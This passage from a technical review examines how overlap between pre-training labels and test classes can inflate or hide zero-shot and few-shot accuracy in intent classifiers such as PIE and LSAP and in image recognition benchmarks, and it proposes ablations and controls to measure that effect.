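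PIE also builds on MPNet. If the same tendency holds for PIE, words such as "please", "my" and "is" have little influence. "Please play my favorite song" then reduces to roughly "play favorite song", and "that song is my favorite" to "song favorite", so the main remaining difference is the word "play".

Encoders without any intent training have a related weakness. In *Exploring Description-Augmented Dataless Intent Classification*, Hu, Khosmood and Edalat (2024) noted that the embeddings of general-purpose encoders tended to capture an utterance's topic better than the requested action. Their example is "PlayMusic" and "AddToPlaylist" in Snips, which are both about songs. To counter this, they masked the object of each sentence, such as the song, and added the masked sentence's embedding to the original's. Combined with a paraphrase of the utterance, this reduced errors between Snips intents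 with shared objects by 29%.

Topic words are still essential. One of the encoders scored 44.8 on average across four datasets with the masked sentences alone, compared with 71.6 with the full utterances (the score is the mean of accuracy and F1, which also counts false alarms). An encoder that relies heavily on "song" will usually be right, because few intents involve songs, but it fails when two of the candidate intents do.

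### Gains and losses around a seen label

Sung and colleagues found an error of this kind in PIE. Its training data labeled "please play my favorite song" as "play music", and in the test PIE gave the same label to "that song is my favorite", when the correct label was "music likeness". They suggest this partly explains why accuracy on two datasets rose slightly when they removed the overlapping intents from the test.

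Seen-label bias is the tendency to predict labels from pre-training even when another label is right. This one example fits that description, but Sung and colleagues don't report how many such errors PIE made or what the original paraphrase encoder predicted for the same utterance. PIE may have inherited the error, since general-purpose encoders already confuse intents about songs. One could test this by running both encoders on the same queries and counting how many predictions changed from a correct label to a wrong "play music", and how many changed from a wrong label to a correct "play music".

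The same training can cause both kinds of change. The scores in this table are invented, on the assumption that training on "play music" raises that label's similarity by 0.20 for requests to play something and by 0.10 for other remarks about music, and leaves the other label's score unchanged.

| Query | Correct label | "play music" before → after | "music likeness" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
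| "play some jazz" | play music | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.40 | Right both times |
| "put on my morning mix" | play music | 0.41 → 0.61 | 0.48 | Wrong, then right |
| "that song is my favorite" | music likeness | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.55 | Right, then wrong |
| "I can't stand this band" | music likeness | 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.52 | Right both times |

Accuracy is 75% before and after, although two of the four predictions changed. In general,

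$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{queries corrected} - \text{queries newly wrong}}{\text{all queries}}$$

Accuracy rises by four points if 100 test queries include seven like the morning mix and three like the favorite song, and falls by four points if those counts are reversed. Overlap can therefore lower a score even when the training pair was correct and the model learned it well.

A single seen label can add little to overall accuracy when there are many candidates. HWU64, for example, has 25 test intents in each class split. If every intent has the same number of queries and the model already gets 70% of the "play music" queries right, perfect accuracy on that intent would add only $0.30/25 = 1.2$ points to the total. The gain would disappear if the model also began to mislabel a tenth of the queries from each of three neighbouring intents as "play music".

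Tests with few candidates hide most of these losses. If both music intents are among the 25, a random 5-way task that includes "music likeness" also includes "play music" only one time in six ($4/24$). In the other tasks, the model cannot make this error because the seen label is not a candidate. The same encoder can therefore score higher or lower on classes near a seen label depending on how many candidates the test includes.

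### Correcting the bias towards seen classes

Researchers in image recognition have studied a much stronger form of this bias. In ordinary zero-shot learning, a model trained on some classes chooses only among new ones. In generalised zero-shot learning, it chooses among both the old and the new. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) compared the two settings on AwA, a collection of animal photographs with 40 seen and 10 unseen classes. One method classified 73.4% of the images from unseen classes correctly when only the unseen classes were candidates. With all 50 classes as candidates, accuracy on the same images fell to 0.4%, below the 2% expected from random guessing, while accuracy on the seen classes stayed at 81.0%.

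Chao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of negative examples. The classifier for a seen class is never trained on images from the unseen classes, so it doesn't learn to give them low scores. PIE's training has the same gap if "play music" is among the training names but no label for liking music is. The effect should be much smaller in PIE, because only two of HWU64's 64 names matched the training names, compared with 40 seen classes out of 50 in AwA, and because PIE scores seen and unseen names with one encoder.

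The remedy that Chao and colleagues proposed, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant from the score of every seen class. If $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ and $S$ is the set of seen classes, the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\,\big(f_c(x) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[c \in S]\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two groups. The rule leaves the predictions unchanged when $\gamma$ is zero and excludes the seen classes altogether when it is very large. In the invented example, subtracting 0.08 from the "play music" scores makes all four answers correct. The morning mix drops to 0.53, still above the rival label's 0.48, and the favorite song drops to 0.52, now below 0.55. Subtracting 0.15 would make the morning mix wrong, because its score would fall to 0.46.

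Any single value of $\gamma$ favours either the seen or the unseen classes, so Chao and colleagues plotted accuracy on unseen classes against accuracy on seen classes across all values and measured the area under the curve. On AwA, the method described above scored 0.583 with calibrated stacking. Rules that first tested whether an image looked new, and then chose among only the seen or only the unseen classes, scored at most 0.424.

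The correction is still in use, and *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) applies the same formula. The correction works because training on some classes can distort the scores of the others without destroying what the model has learned about them. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) gives direct evidence for this from image classifiers that could recognise many classes and were then trained further on only some of them. Accuracy on the remaining classes dropped sharply, but the features needed to tell those classes apart remained intact and often improved. The main problem was a mismatch in the scale of the scores, and a simple calibration recovered the lost accuracy.

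Hu, Khosmood and Edalat point out that intent classifiers trained on a subset of intents also tend to favour those intents, so calibration is worth trying on an encoder such as PIE. It could also help diagnose errors. If a small $\gamma$ moved "that song is my favorite" back to "music likeness" without losing real requests for music, the problem would be that the "play music" scores were too high overall. If every value that fixed the error also lost many such requests, the problem would be that the encoder didn't separate the two intents, which no constant could fix.

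Before calibrating, researchers must decide which test labels count as seen, which depends on uncertain matching of names and meanings. The formula also treats every class as fully seen or fully unseen, although pre-training may have covered only part of a broad intent. Researchers must then choose $\gamma$ on validation classes, because choosing it on the test queries would inflate the corrected score.

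### Wrong names and shuffled pairs

PIE's results leave open how much a model depends on what it has learned about label names. Mueller and colleagues tested this more directly with LSAP by breaking the link between utterances and label names. LSAP gives T5, a language model that takes in and produces text, extra training in which it fills in each utterance's masked label. The model then trains on a few labelled examples from the test dataset and writes out a label for each new utterance.

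The first experiment gave every intent in Snips, the test dataset, the name of another Snips intent, so a request for music might be labeled "GetWeather". The few training examples and the test used the same swapped names, so the new labeling was consistent and the model could learn it.

In the second experiment, they left the names in Snips unchanged and shuffled the labels in LSAP's pre-training data. The model was trained on the same utterances and labels, each as often as before, but paired at random. The table gives accuracy on Snips, calculated from the published results and differences.

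| Examples per intent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAP | 88.7% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 94.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| LSAP, Snips names exchanged | 65.1% | 81.1% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| LSAP, pre-training labels shuffled | 46.3% | 63.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 79.3% | 83.2% |
| Plain T5 | 71.1% | 79.5% | 89.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 96.5% |

Exchanging the names lowered the score by 23.6 points with one example per intent, 1.8 with four and 0.2 with 32. A few examples were enough to teach the model that "GetWeather" now meant playing music. On ATIS, the set of flight questions, the drop shrank more slowly, from 35.7 points with one example to 2.8 with 32. This fits the expectation that prior knowledge of names matters less with more examples, although the drop on ATIS was still 6.9 points with eight.

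Shuffling the pre-training labels did more lasting damage, lowering the score by 42.4 points with one example per intent and still by 14.1 with 32. This left the model well below plain T5, which had no extra training. The shuffled pairs trained the model to produce labels unrelated to the utterance, and 32 correct examples per intent did not fully undo this. A deliberately scrambled corpus is an extreme case, but it suggests that if pre-training used a test label in a different sense, extra examples may not remove the harm quickly.

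Pre-training on correct pairs, by contrast, helped with more than familiar names. With two or more examples per intent, LSAP did at least as well with the wrong names as plain T5 did with the right ones. On Yahoo! Answers, where questions are sorted by topic, LSAP raised one-shot accuracy from 41.9% to 49.2%, although none of the topic names was a complete label in its pre-training data. Some were part of longer labels, such as "Get health information".

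Label training can even reduce a model's preference for particular labels. Plain T5 gave the label "SearchCreativeWork" to utterances from many Snips intents, even though its training examples were balanced. This error almost disappeared after LSAP's extra training. If a model predicts a label too often, that is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the label was in its pre-training data.

The 23.6-point loss reflects much more than the value of overlap. The experiment exchanged all seven Snips label names, but Mueller and colleagues mention only "PlayMusic" as shared with the pre-training data. The exchange also replaced helpful names with misleading ones. Labeling a music request "GetWeather" will mislead any model that has learned what "weather" means, even if it has never seen an intent label.

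Plain T5 could show how much of the loss comes from this general knowledge of English, but its published result is ambiguous. The results table lists a difference of −18.0 points for T5 at one example, and according to the caption, all differences are relative to LSAP. Subtracting 18.0 from LSAP's 88.7% gives 70.7%, which would mean T5 lost only 0.4 points from its original 71.1%. However, on this reading, T5 would also have done better with wrong names than with correct ones at all other numbers of examples. On weather requests from another dataset, TOPv2, it would have gained 12 points from the wrong names at one example.

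The figure is more plausibly T5's own drop, from 71.1% to 53.1%. If so, plain T5 already has most of LSAP's sensitivity to names, and the extra training adds only 5.6 points. On the other reading, almost all of that sensitivity comes from the extra training.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a version of T5 on LSAP's utterances without the labels. On ATIS, with one example per intent, exchanging the names lowered this model's score by 39 or 41 points, depending on the reading, and LSAP's by 35.7. One-shot results on ATIS vary widely between runs, so the small difference means little. On either reading, the model that had not seen the labels in its extra training was about as sensitive to wrong names as the one that had, so a large drop after renaming is not enough to establish overlap.

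### Renamed labels in prompts

Renaming experiments on large language models that classify from a prompt, without further training, face the same difficulty. The model may get the right answer from the label's name, a definition in the prompt or the examples, and when these all agree, ordinary accuracy doesn't show which the model used. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points this out and separates the three sources by making them conflict, for instance by attaching a definition to a different label.

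Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, prompted eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with examples whose labels were flipped, such as positive reviews marked negative. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified film reviews with 90.4% accuracy without examples and 92.5% with eight correct examples. With eight flipped examples, it used the labels in their ordinary sense in 47.4% of its answers and in the flipped sense in 52.6%. A single flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks.

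Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot override the learned meaning of a label, and emphasises an override rate of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model. The 52.6% is more informative and shows that eight examples moved the model about halfway. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports more optimistic results, as every model in its flipping experiments could learn the new meanings from examples. Both results fit the pattern in LSAP, where the learned meaning of a name is strong at first and weakens as contrary examples accumulate.

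Meaningless names remove the familiar name without adding a misleading one, but they also change which words the model is likely to produce. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked small models to label descriptions of animals as "dog" or "cat" but gave the examples random labels such as "foo" and "vex". The models then put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The labels in the prompt had become the set of possible answers. An experimenter who replaces intent names with nonsense should therefore compare scores only across the intended candidates.

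Liu also found that when every example had the wrong animal's name, the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B still favoured the right animal in nearly all cases, but later layers overrode it. As with calibration, a wrong final label does not prove that the model failed to recognise the class.

Tests that replace label names are harder to interpret if the original names remain elsewhere in the prompt. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tested whether language models follow written definitions when sorting political events into categories. One test replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", and another swapped the names. But the instructions and some definitions still mentioned the original names, so, as the paper acknowledges, the results don't isolate the effect of familiar labels.

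Even sensible new names can change accuracy for reasons unrelated to overlap. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification*, asked language models to write more descriptive intent names. The prompt for each query contained the 20 most similar training examples. Rewriting every name once for all queries lowered the accuracy of Llama3-8B on Clinc150 from 95.0% to 87.6%. Rewriting the names separately for each query, to distinguish the intents among the retrieved examples, raised it to 95.5%.

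If the model had relied mainly on memory of Clinc150's original names, both kinds of renaming should have hurt performance. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the names distinguish the intents that compete for a given query. The 7.4-point loss also shows that names can matter with 20 examples in the prompt, so LSAP's rapid recovery on Snips does not generalize to every model and dataset.

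A renaming test for overlap therefore needs a comparison that removes these general effects. One could rename both the overlapping classes and a similar group of non-overlapping classes, using new names of equal clarity, and test the model with and without the label training. If $D$ is the loss of accuracy after renaming, the part specific to the learned names is roughly

$$\big[D_{\text{trained}}^{\text{overlap}} - D_{\text{trained}}^{\text{other}}\big] - \big[D_{\text{base}}^{\text{overlap}} - D_{\text{base}}^{\text{other}}\big]$$

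For PIE, the base model would be the paraphrase encoder it started from. Suppose renaming lowered PIE's score by 6 points on overlapping classes and 4 on the others, and lowered the base model's score by 3 points on both. The estimate would be $(6-4)-(3-3) = 2$ points on the overlapping classes. HWU64 has only two overlapping classes, so one awkward name could produce a difference that large, and the test would need several sets of new names.

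This comparison would measure only the effect of the name. If "start a song" replaced "play music", the embeddings of the two names would probably be close, and PIE would keep much of what it had learned about such requests. A result near zero could mean that pre-training gave no advantage on the class, or that the advantage did not depend on the class's exact name.

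## Removing overlapping classes from the test set

The quickest ablation is to remove the overlapping classes from the test set and measure accuracy again, leaving the model and the label names unchanged. This takes minutes once a list of shared labels exists. Sung and colleagues ran it on PIE at K = 0, with every intent in the test split as a candidate. They left out Liu54, which shares no intent names with PIE's pre-training data.

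| Dataset | Candidates | All intents | Without overlapping intents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 27 | 71.4% | 72.0% | +0.6 |
| HWU64 | 25 | 68.7% | 69.6% | +0.9 |
| Clinc150 | 50 | 83.1% | 82.8% | −0.3 |

They concluded that the effect was small enough to neglect, and attributed the two rises partly to seen-label bias, citing the "play music" error as an example. That may be correct, but the Banking77 figures are also consistent with overlap having raised PIE's score by half a point. Removing a class removes its queries and usually also a wrong answer that the remaining queries could have received, and these two effects can cancel.

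### How much the overlapping classes could add

Suppose that a share $p$ of the test classes overlaps with pre-training and that every class has the same number of queries. Let $A_{\text{overlap}}$ be the accuracy on queries from the overlapping classes and $A_{\text{clean}}$ the accuracy on all other queries, in both cases with the full list of labels as candidates. The reported accuracy is then the weighted average

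$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{overlap}}$$

Subtracting $A_{\text{clean}}$ from both sides gives the amount that the overlapping classes add to the average, or the direct inflation:

$$A - A_{\text{clean}} = p\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}})$$

This is largest when the model gets every query from the overlapping classes right. Setting $A_{\text{overlap}} = 1$ and solving for $A_{\text{clean}}$ gives

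$$A - A_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-A)$$

Three of Banking77's 77 intents overlap by name with pre-training labels. PIE's error rate on the full test set was 28.6%, so removing those three intents could lower its accuracy by at most $\frac{3}{74} \times 28.6 \approx 1.2$ points.

| Dataset | Overlapping share $p$ | PIE's error rate | Largest direct inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 3/77 | 28.6% | 1.2 points |
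| HWU64 | 2/64 | 31.3% | 1.0 point |
| Clinc150 | 6/150 | 16.9% | 0.7 points |

This arithmetic is better evidence than the ablation that the effect is small, since it uses only the class counts and the reported scores, but it rests on several assumptions.

The classes must carry equal weight, as they do in PIE's evaluation, where the released code draws five queries from each class in every episode. In a test that uses each utterance once, $p$ should be the share of queries that belong to overlapping classes, which can be much larger than the share of classes that overlap if those classes are common requests.

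The value of $p$ is also an average over the whole dataset, while each score comes from five test splits that each contain only about a third of the classes. A random Banking77 split of 27 intents would contain 1.05 overlapping intents on average, and about 27% of such splits would contain none. For HWU64, the average is 0.78 and about 37% would contain none. At the extreme, if both of HWU64's shared intents were in all five test splits, $p$ would be 2/25 and the limit would rise to 2.7 points. The splits are public, so anyone can replace the average with the actual count.

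The formula also assumes that, without the overlap, the model would have done as well on the overlapping classes as on the clean ones. If the three Banking77 intents are unusually hard and the model would otherwise have scored 50% on them, perfect accuracy on them would raise overall accuracy by 1.9 points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, reports a related check. It compares CLIP's accuracy on all test images with its accuracy on those that had no near-duplicate in the training data, which is the same difference, $A - A_{\text{clean}}$, computed by removing individual images instead of whole classes. The paper warns that the overlapping and clean subsets may differ in other ways, so the difference need not be due to overlap.

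The 3/77 figure includes only intents with shared names. If a search by meaning found ten overlapping intents in Banking77, the limit would be $\frac{10}{67} \times 28.6 = 4.3$ points. The formula works for any definition of overlap, but a limit computed from names does not apply to concept overlap.

### A shorter list of labels

At K = 0, PIE compares the query with each label name separately, so deleting one label doesn't change the scores of the others. Queries that PIE already classified correctly stay correct, and a misclassified query becomes correct if the deleted label was the only one that scored above the right answer. Deleting labels therefore can't lower accuracy on the remaining queries and may raise it.

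How much it rises depends on where the errors fall. If they spread evenly over the $N-1$ wrong labels, each label receives a fraction $1/(N-1)$ of them, and deleting $m$ labels recovers at most

$$m \times \frac{1-A}{N-1}$$

The gain reaches this limit only if the right answer came second every time. For Banking77, with an average of $m = 1.05$ deleted labels, the limit is $1.05 \times 28.6/26 = 1.2$ points. It is 1.0 points for HWU64 and 0.7 points for Clinc150. These are rough estimates from the published scores, and Sung and colleagues do not report the corresponding measurements.

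They match the limits on direct inflation almost exactly because $m = pN$ on average, so both expressions come to roughly $p(1-A)$ when $p$ is small and $N$ is large. The shorter list can therefore hide even the largest possible direct inflation. If PIE had classified every overlapping query correctly, removing the overlapping classes could still have left its score unchanged.

Other work on the number of classes helps to narrow the estimate. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) derives how accuracy depends on the length of the list when classes are random draws from a larger population and the classifier learns to score each one independently. Let $U$ be the probability that a query's right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. $U$ varies from query to query. With $k$ candidates, the right label has to beat $k-1$ wrong ones, so the expected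 accuracy is

$$A(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[U^{\,k-1}\big]$$

Each extra label lowers accuracy by less as the list grows, because the classifier already misclassifies many of the queries that a new label could affect. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) adds that the size of the drop differs between classifiers and datasets, so the curve of accuracy against number of labels has to be estimated from the model and test being studied.

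PIE's published results include two points on this curve for each dataset. Its zero-shot accuracy on Banking77 was 88.3% with five candidates and 71.4% with 27, an average drop of 0.77 points per added label. Since the curve flattens, each of the last few labels lowers accuracy by less than this average, so deleting 1.05 random labels should raise accuracy by at most 0.8 points. If we assume that accuracy falls by the same amount each time the list doubles, which is a common shape, the gain is about 0.4 points.

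| Dataset | Labels deleted, on average | Limit if errors spread evenly | Limit from the 5-way score | Estimate if each doubling costs the same | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| HWU64 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.9 |
| Clinc150 | 2.00 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

All three reported changes are below the even-spread limit, so a shorter label list could explain both rises without seen-label bias. But the rise on HWU64 is larger than deleting random labels should produce on average. Either PIE did worse on the two overlapping intents than on the rest, or it wrongly predicted their labels disproportionately often. The second possibility would support Sung and colleagues' explanation.

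The decomposition turns these possibilities into accuracies on the overlapping intents, assuming that the ablation removed their labels as well as their queries:

| Dataset | If the shorter list added nothing | If it added the even-spread limit |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 57% | 85% |
| HWU64 | 41% | 72% |
| Clinc150 | 90% | 100% (the maximum) |

PIE's accuracy on the other Banking77 intents would be 71–72% in either case. The published rise could therefore have occurred whether PIE scored 15 points worse or 14 points better on the overlapping intents than on the others. The fall of 0.3 points on Clinc150 is more informative. A shorter list of intents cannot lower accuracy on those that remain, so PIE must have scored at least 7 or 8 points better on the overlapping intents than on the rest. This decline is the only one in the ablation and its clearest sign of possible inflation, although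 the overlapping intents may just be easy.

### Did the ablation remove the labels too?

Sung and colleagues write that they measured performance using only non-overlapping intents, which suggests that they removed the overlapping labels as well as the queries. Their explanation for the higher score also suggests this. The mislabelled utterance belongs to "music likeness", which does not overlap with pre-training and so stays in the test. If they had removed only the queries, PIE would still have labelled it "play music", and seen-label bias could not explain the higher score.

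This explanation is also an effect of the shorter list, but here one label accounts for an unusually large number of errors. Suppose that, in a split with 25 intents, the classifier labels half of the "music likeness" queries "play music" and ranks the right label second each time. Deleting "play music" would raise accuracy on the remaining queries by $0.5/24$, or 2.1 points, twice the even-spread limit for HWU64. The music example cannot explain the rise on Banking77, which has only banking intents. A similar bias between banking labels might, but Sung and colleagues give no example of one.

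The public code for PIE, Amazon's *intent aware encoder*, doesn't show whether the overlapping labels were removed from the candidates as well as the queries. Neither the evaluation script nor the data loader has an option for removing overlapping intents. But the loader takes both queries and candidates from the classes in the test file, and if the user requests more candidates than the file contains, it lowers the number without a warning. The easiest way to run the ablation is to delete the overlapping intents from the file and rerun the script with the same settings, which would also remove their labels from the candidates. The published table lists 27, 25 and 50 candidates for both rows, but those numbers may describe only the original test.

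Random sampling of queries probably did not cause the changes. The script for evaluating PIE without further training runs 600 episodes, so a Banking77 split produces $600 \times 27 \times 5 = 81{,}000$ predictions, and the sampling error of the average over five splits is under 0.1 points.

A 5-way test avoids part of the difficulty because each episode still has five candidates after one of 27 classes is removed, although a different class may take the removed one's place. It also hides most of the seen-label bias. Lifchitz and colleagues removed six miniImageNet classes in a setting of this kind, of which two were test classes, three were training classes and one was a validation class. Removing training classes adds another complication, because a method that trains on them then has less to learn from. Scores on the reduced dataset are best compared with other scores on the same reduced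 dataset.

### Separating queries from labels

The two effects are easy to separate because the experimenter can remove queries and labels independently. Let $A'$ be the accuracy on the clean queries after the overlapping labels have gone. The change that Sung and colleagues report then has two parts:

$$A' - A = \underbrace{(A' - A_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{gain from fewer labels}} - \underbrace{p\,(A_{\text{overlap}} - A_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{direct inflation}}$$

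Removing the queries from overlapping classes while keeping those classes' labels as candidates measures the direct inflation. Then removing those labels too, with the same remaining queries, measures the gain from having fewer labels to choose from.

Chao and colleagues varied the candidate labels in the same way for images from unseen classes. $A'$ corresponds to their accuracy with only the unseen labels as candidates, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ to their accuracy with all labels. *Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification* (2017), which follows their protocol, explains that the full list is harder because it has more candidates and because the scores favour the seen classes. The gap between $A'$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ includes both effects, so it does not measure seen-label bias alone.

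The standard ablation can point in the wrong direction. In an invented example, a test has 25 intents with 40 queries each, and only "play music" overlaps with the intent training.

| Correct answers | Before intent training | After intent training |
|---|---|---|
| "Play music" queries | 28 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Other queries, all 25 labels | 600 of 960 | 660 of 960 |
| Other queries, without the "play music" label | 608 of 960 | 680 of 960 |

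After intent training, the encoder answers 698 of the 1,000 queries correctly, or 69.8%. Removing only the "play music" queries lowers the score to 68.8%, so this class had added one point to the average. Removing the label as well raises the score to 70.8%. An experimenter who ran only the second version would see a one-point gain over the original 69.8% and might conclude that the model had not benefited from the overlap, even though it answers 95% of the "play music" queries correctly.

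Deleting the label "play music" recovered 20 queries, so the encoder must have wrongly assigned at least 20 queries to it. The encoder gets 300 queries from the other classes wrong, and an even spread of those errors would give each of the 24 wrong labels only 12.5.

### Controls for class removal

Models often choose some labels wrongly for reasons unrelated to pre-training, and some classes are easier than others. A control is therefore to remove the same number of randomly chosen non-overlapping classes, and to repeat this many times. On average, the random classes are as hard as the test as a whole, so the mean change in score reflects only having fewer labels to choose from. The spread of the changes shows how much the score depends on which classes are removed.

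That spread is probably large for PIE. Removing one class with accuracy $a$ from a split of 27 changes the average query accuracy $A$ by $(A-a)/26$. Removing a class at 30% would raise Banking77's score by 1.6 points, and removing one at 100% would lower it by 1.1. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, removing three arbitrary intents from every split that contains them would typically move the five-split average by about 0.6 points in either direction. The reported rise on Banking77 is the same size.

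Each random control should remove classes in the same way as the overlap removal does. Banking77 has three overlapping intents, so each control draws three of the other 74 and removes them from every test split that contains them. Drawing a new class separately for each split would average out more of the differences between classes, and the control results would vary too little.

Randomly chosen control classes may still be poor matches if the overlapping intents are everyday requests that resemble many other intents, such as "play music". The controls can instead be classes on which the encoder had similar accuracy before its intent training, or classes whose names are about as similar to other class names. Exact matching is seldom possible with only two or three overlapping classes, so the results for each class are worth reporting as well as the average.

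The remaining control repeats the removal using the encoder from before intent training, which for PIE is the paraphrase encoder. If the overlapping intents are easy to classify with any encoder, they will be easy to classify with this one too.

In the invented example, intent training raised the number of correct "play music" answers from 28 to 38. Accuracy on the other queries also rose, from 62.5% to 68.75%, and an equal improvement on "play music" would have added 2.5 correct answers. The remaining 7.5 are an advantage specific to the seen class, worth 0.75 points on the whole test. Deleting the "play music" label corrects 20 queries from other classes after training, compared with 8 before, so the label causes 12 more errors after training, a loss of 1.2 points. The net effect is a loss of about 0.45 points.

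This calculation assumes that "play music" would have improved as much as the other intents if its pairs had been absent from training. It also needs a small correction, because the weaker encoder makes more errors and so gains more from any shorter list of intents. On HWU64, the even-spread limit is 1.3 points for the paraphrase encoder and 1.0 for PIE. Comparing each encoder with its own random removals first corrects for most of this difference.

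### A procedure

At K = 0, all of these tests can use the same scores, because a label's score does not depend on the other candidates.

1. List the overlapping classes and write down the matching rule before looking at any results. Count how many of them occur in each test split.
2. Run the model and its starting encoder on every test query, and save each query's score for every label.
3. Keep all labels as candidates and compute accuracy separately for the overlapping and the other classes. Multiply the difference by the overlapping share of the queries to get the direct inflation.
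4. Delete the overlapping labels and choose the best remaining label for each of the other queries. Record how many answers become correct.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for at least 1,000 random sets of non-overlapping classes, each as large as the overlapping set.
6. For both encoders, subtract the average random result from the result for the overlapping classes, and note how many random sets gave a result at least as extreme.
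7. Subtract the starting encoder's figures from the model's.
8. Report the direct inflation and the gain from fewer labels separately, with the number of classes and queries behind each.

The public code for PIE saves the text, the correct label and the predicted label of every query. That is enough for step 3 and for counting how many clean queries the model assigned to an overlapping label. Step 4 also needs the second-best label, which the code computes but does not save.

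When K is 1 or more, every condition must use the same support examples. Reusing the random seed does not ensure this in Amazon's code, because the loader shuffles the classes in turn and deleting one changes the later shuffles. Saving the episodes and removing classes from the saved copies is safer. When a large language model chooses from labels in a prompt, deleting a label changes the prompt and may change how the model treats the remaining labels. Step 4 and its random controls then require new runs, and some answers that were correct may become wrong.

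## Choosing new test classes that pre-training never covered

Removing overlapping classes shortens the list of candidate labels, which by itself tends to raise accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by replacing the overlapping classes with an equal number that pre-training did not cover. But the new classes may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower score can mean that overlap had inflated the old score, that the new classes are harder, or both.

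### The ImageNet precedent

Researchers in image recognition noticed the problem first. Their zero-shot methods usually used a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes to turn each image into a vector, then learned to match these vectors to class descriptions. In AwA, a dataset of animal photographs, each description lists 85 attributes, such as stripes.

Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) argued in *Zero-Shot Learning* that pre-training the network is part of training the model, so the pre-training classes must not include any test classes. Six of AwA's ten test animals, including the chimpanzee and the giant panda, were among the 1,000 pre-training classes. Three other datasets had the same problem to different degrees, and every method was more accurate on the overlapping test classes than on the rest. Xian et al. therefore chose the same number of new test classes for each dataset, all from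 outside the 1,000.

In an extended study with the same main title, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) compared 13 methods on the old and new tests. The table shows results for two of them, ALE and SYNC, and the average of all 13.

| Dataset | Old test classes in ImageNet | ALE, old → new | SYNC, old → new | Average, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA (animals) | 6 of 10 | 78.6% → 59.9% | 72.2% → 54.0% | 69.8% → 53.3% |
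| aPY (objects) | 7 of 12 | 30.9% → 39.7% | 39.7% → 23.9% | 31.4% → 32.0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 59.1% → 58.1% | 59.1% → 56.3% | 49.9% → 48.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 53.2% → 54.9% | 54.1% → 55.6% | 45.3% → 44.5% |

AwA, SUN and CUB fit the expected pattern, with a large drop where most test classes overlapped and little change elsewhere. A second set of photographs of the same 50 animals gave an average drop of 16.4 points, almost the same as AwA.

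aPY is an exception, because nine of the 13 methods scored higher on the new test even though more than half of the old test classes overlapped with the pre-training classes. The new split also cut the training images from 12,695 to 5,932 and raised the test images from 2,644 to 7,924. For most methods, these other changes must have outweighed any drop in scores from removing the overlap.

Even on AwA, inflation may not explain the whole drop. Another of the methods, SAE, fell from 80.6% to 53.0%. If SAE had also scored 53.0% on the four old test animals that did not overlap, its accuracy on the six overlapping ones would have been

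$$\frac{80.6 - 0.4 \times 53.0}{0.6} = 99.0\%$$

Such a near-perfect score is unlikely for a zero-shot method, so the new animals were probably also somewhat harder than the four old ones.

The new tests also changed the ranking of the methods. SAE fell from first to ninth on AwA, and SYNC fell from second to seventh in a ranking across the datasets. Xian and colleagues took this as a sign that both methods generalise poorly to new classes. That seems too strong for SYNC, which came first in all their standard zero-shot tests on ImageNet classes outside the 1,000 used for training. However, no method led consistently when those 1,000 classes were also candidates. Xian and colleagues also caution that the word vectors used for ImageNet came from SYNC's developers and may have favoured it.

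They also found overlap in SYNC's published result on SUN, 62.8%, which used a network trained on Places. Places shares scenes with SUN's test classes. With a network trained on ImageNet instead, SYNC scored 59.1% on the old test. Because the two results use different networks, the 3.7-point difference is only a rough guide to the effect of the overlap.

Other researchers soon adopted the new splits. In *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Mishra, Reddy and colleagues (2017) reached 85.8% on the old AwA test. They called their results on the old splits inconclusive, however, and based their comparisons on the new ones. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) includes both sets of splits because almost all earlier methods had used the old ones.

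### How TruZe selects test classes

Video researchers continued to divide classes at random. They pre-trained most of their networks on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of 400 actions. Gowda and colleagues compared it with the three usual test datasets and found that it covered 70 of the 101 classes in UCF101, 29 of the 51 in HMDB51 and 13 of the 16 in Olympics. A random set of 31 UCF101 test classes would include about 21 that the network had already learned from labelled videos.

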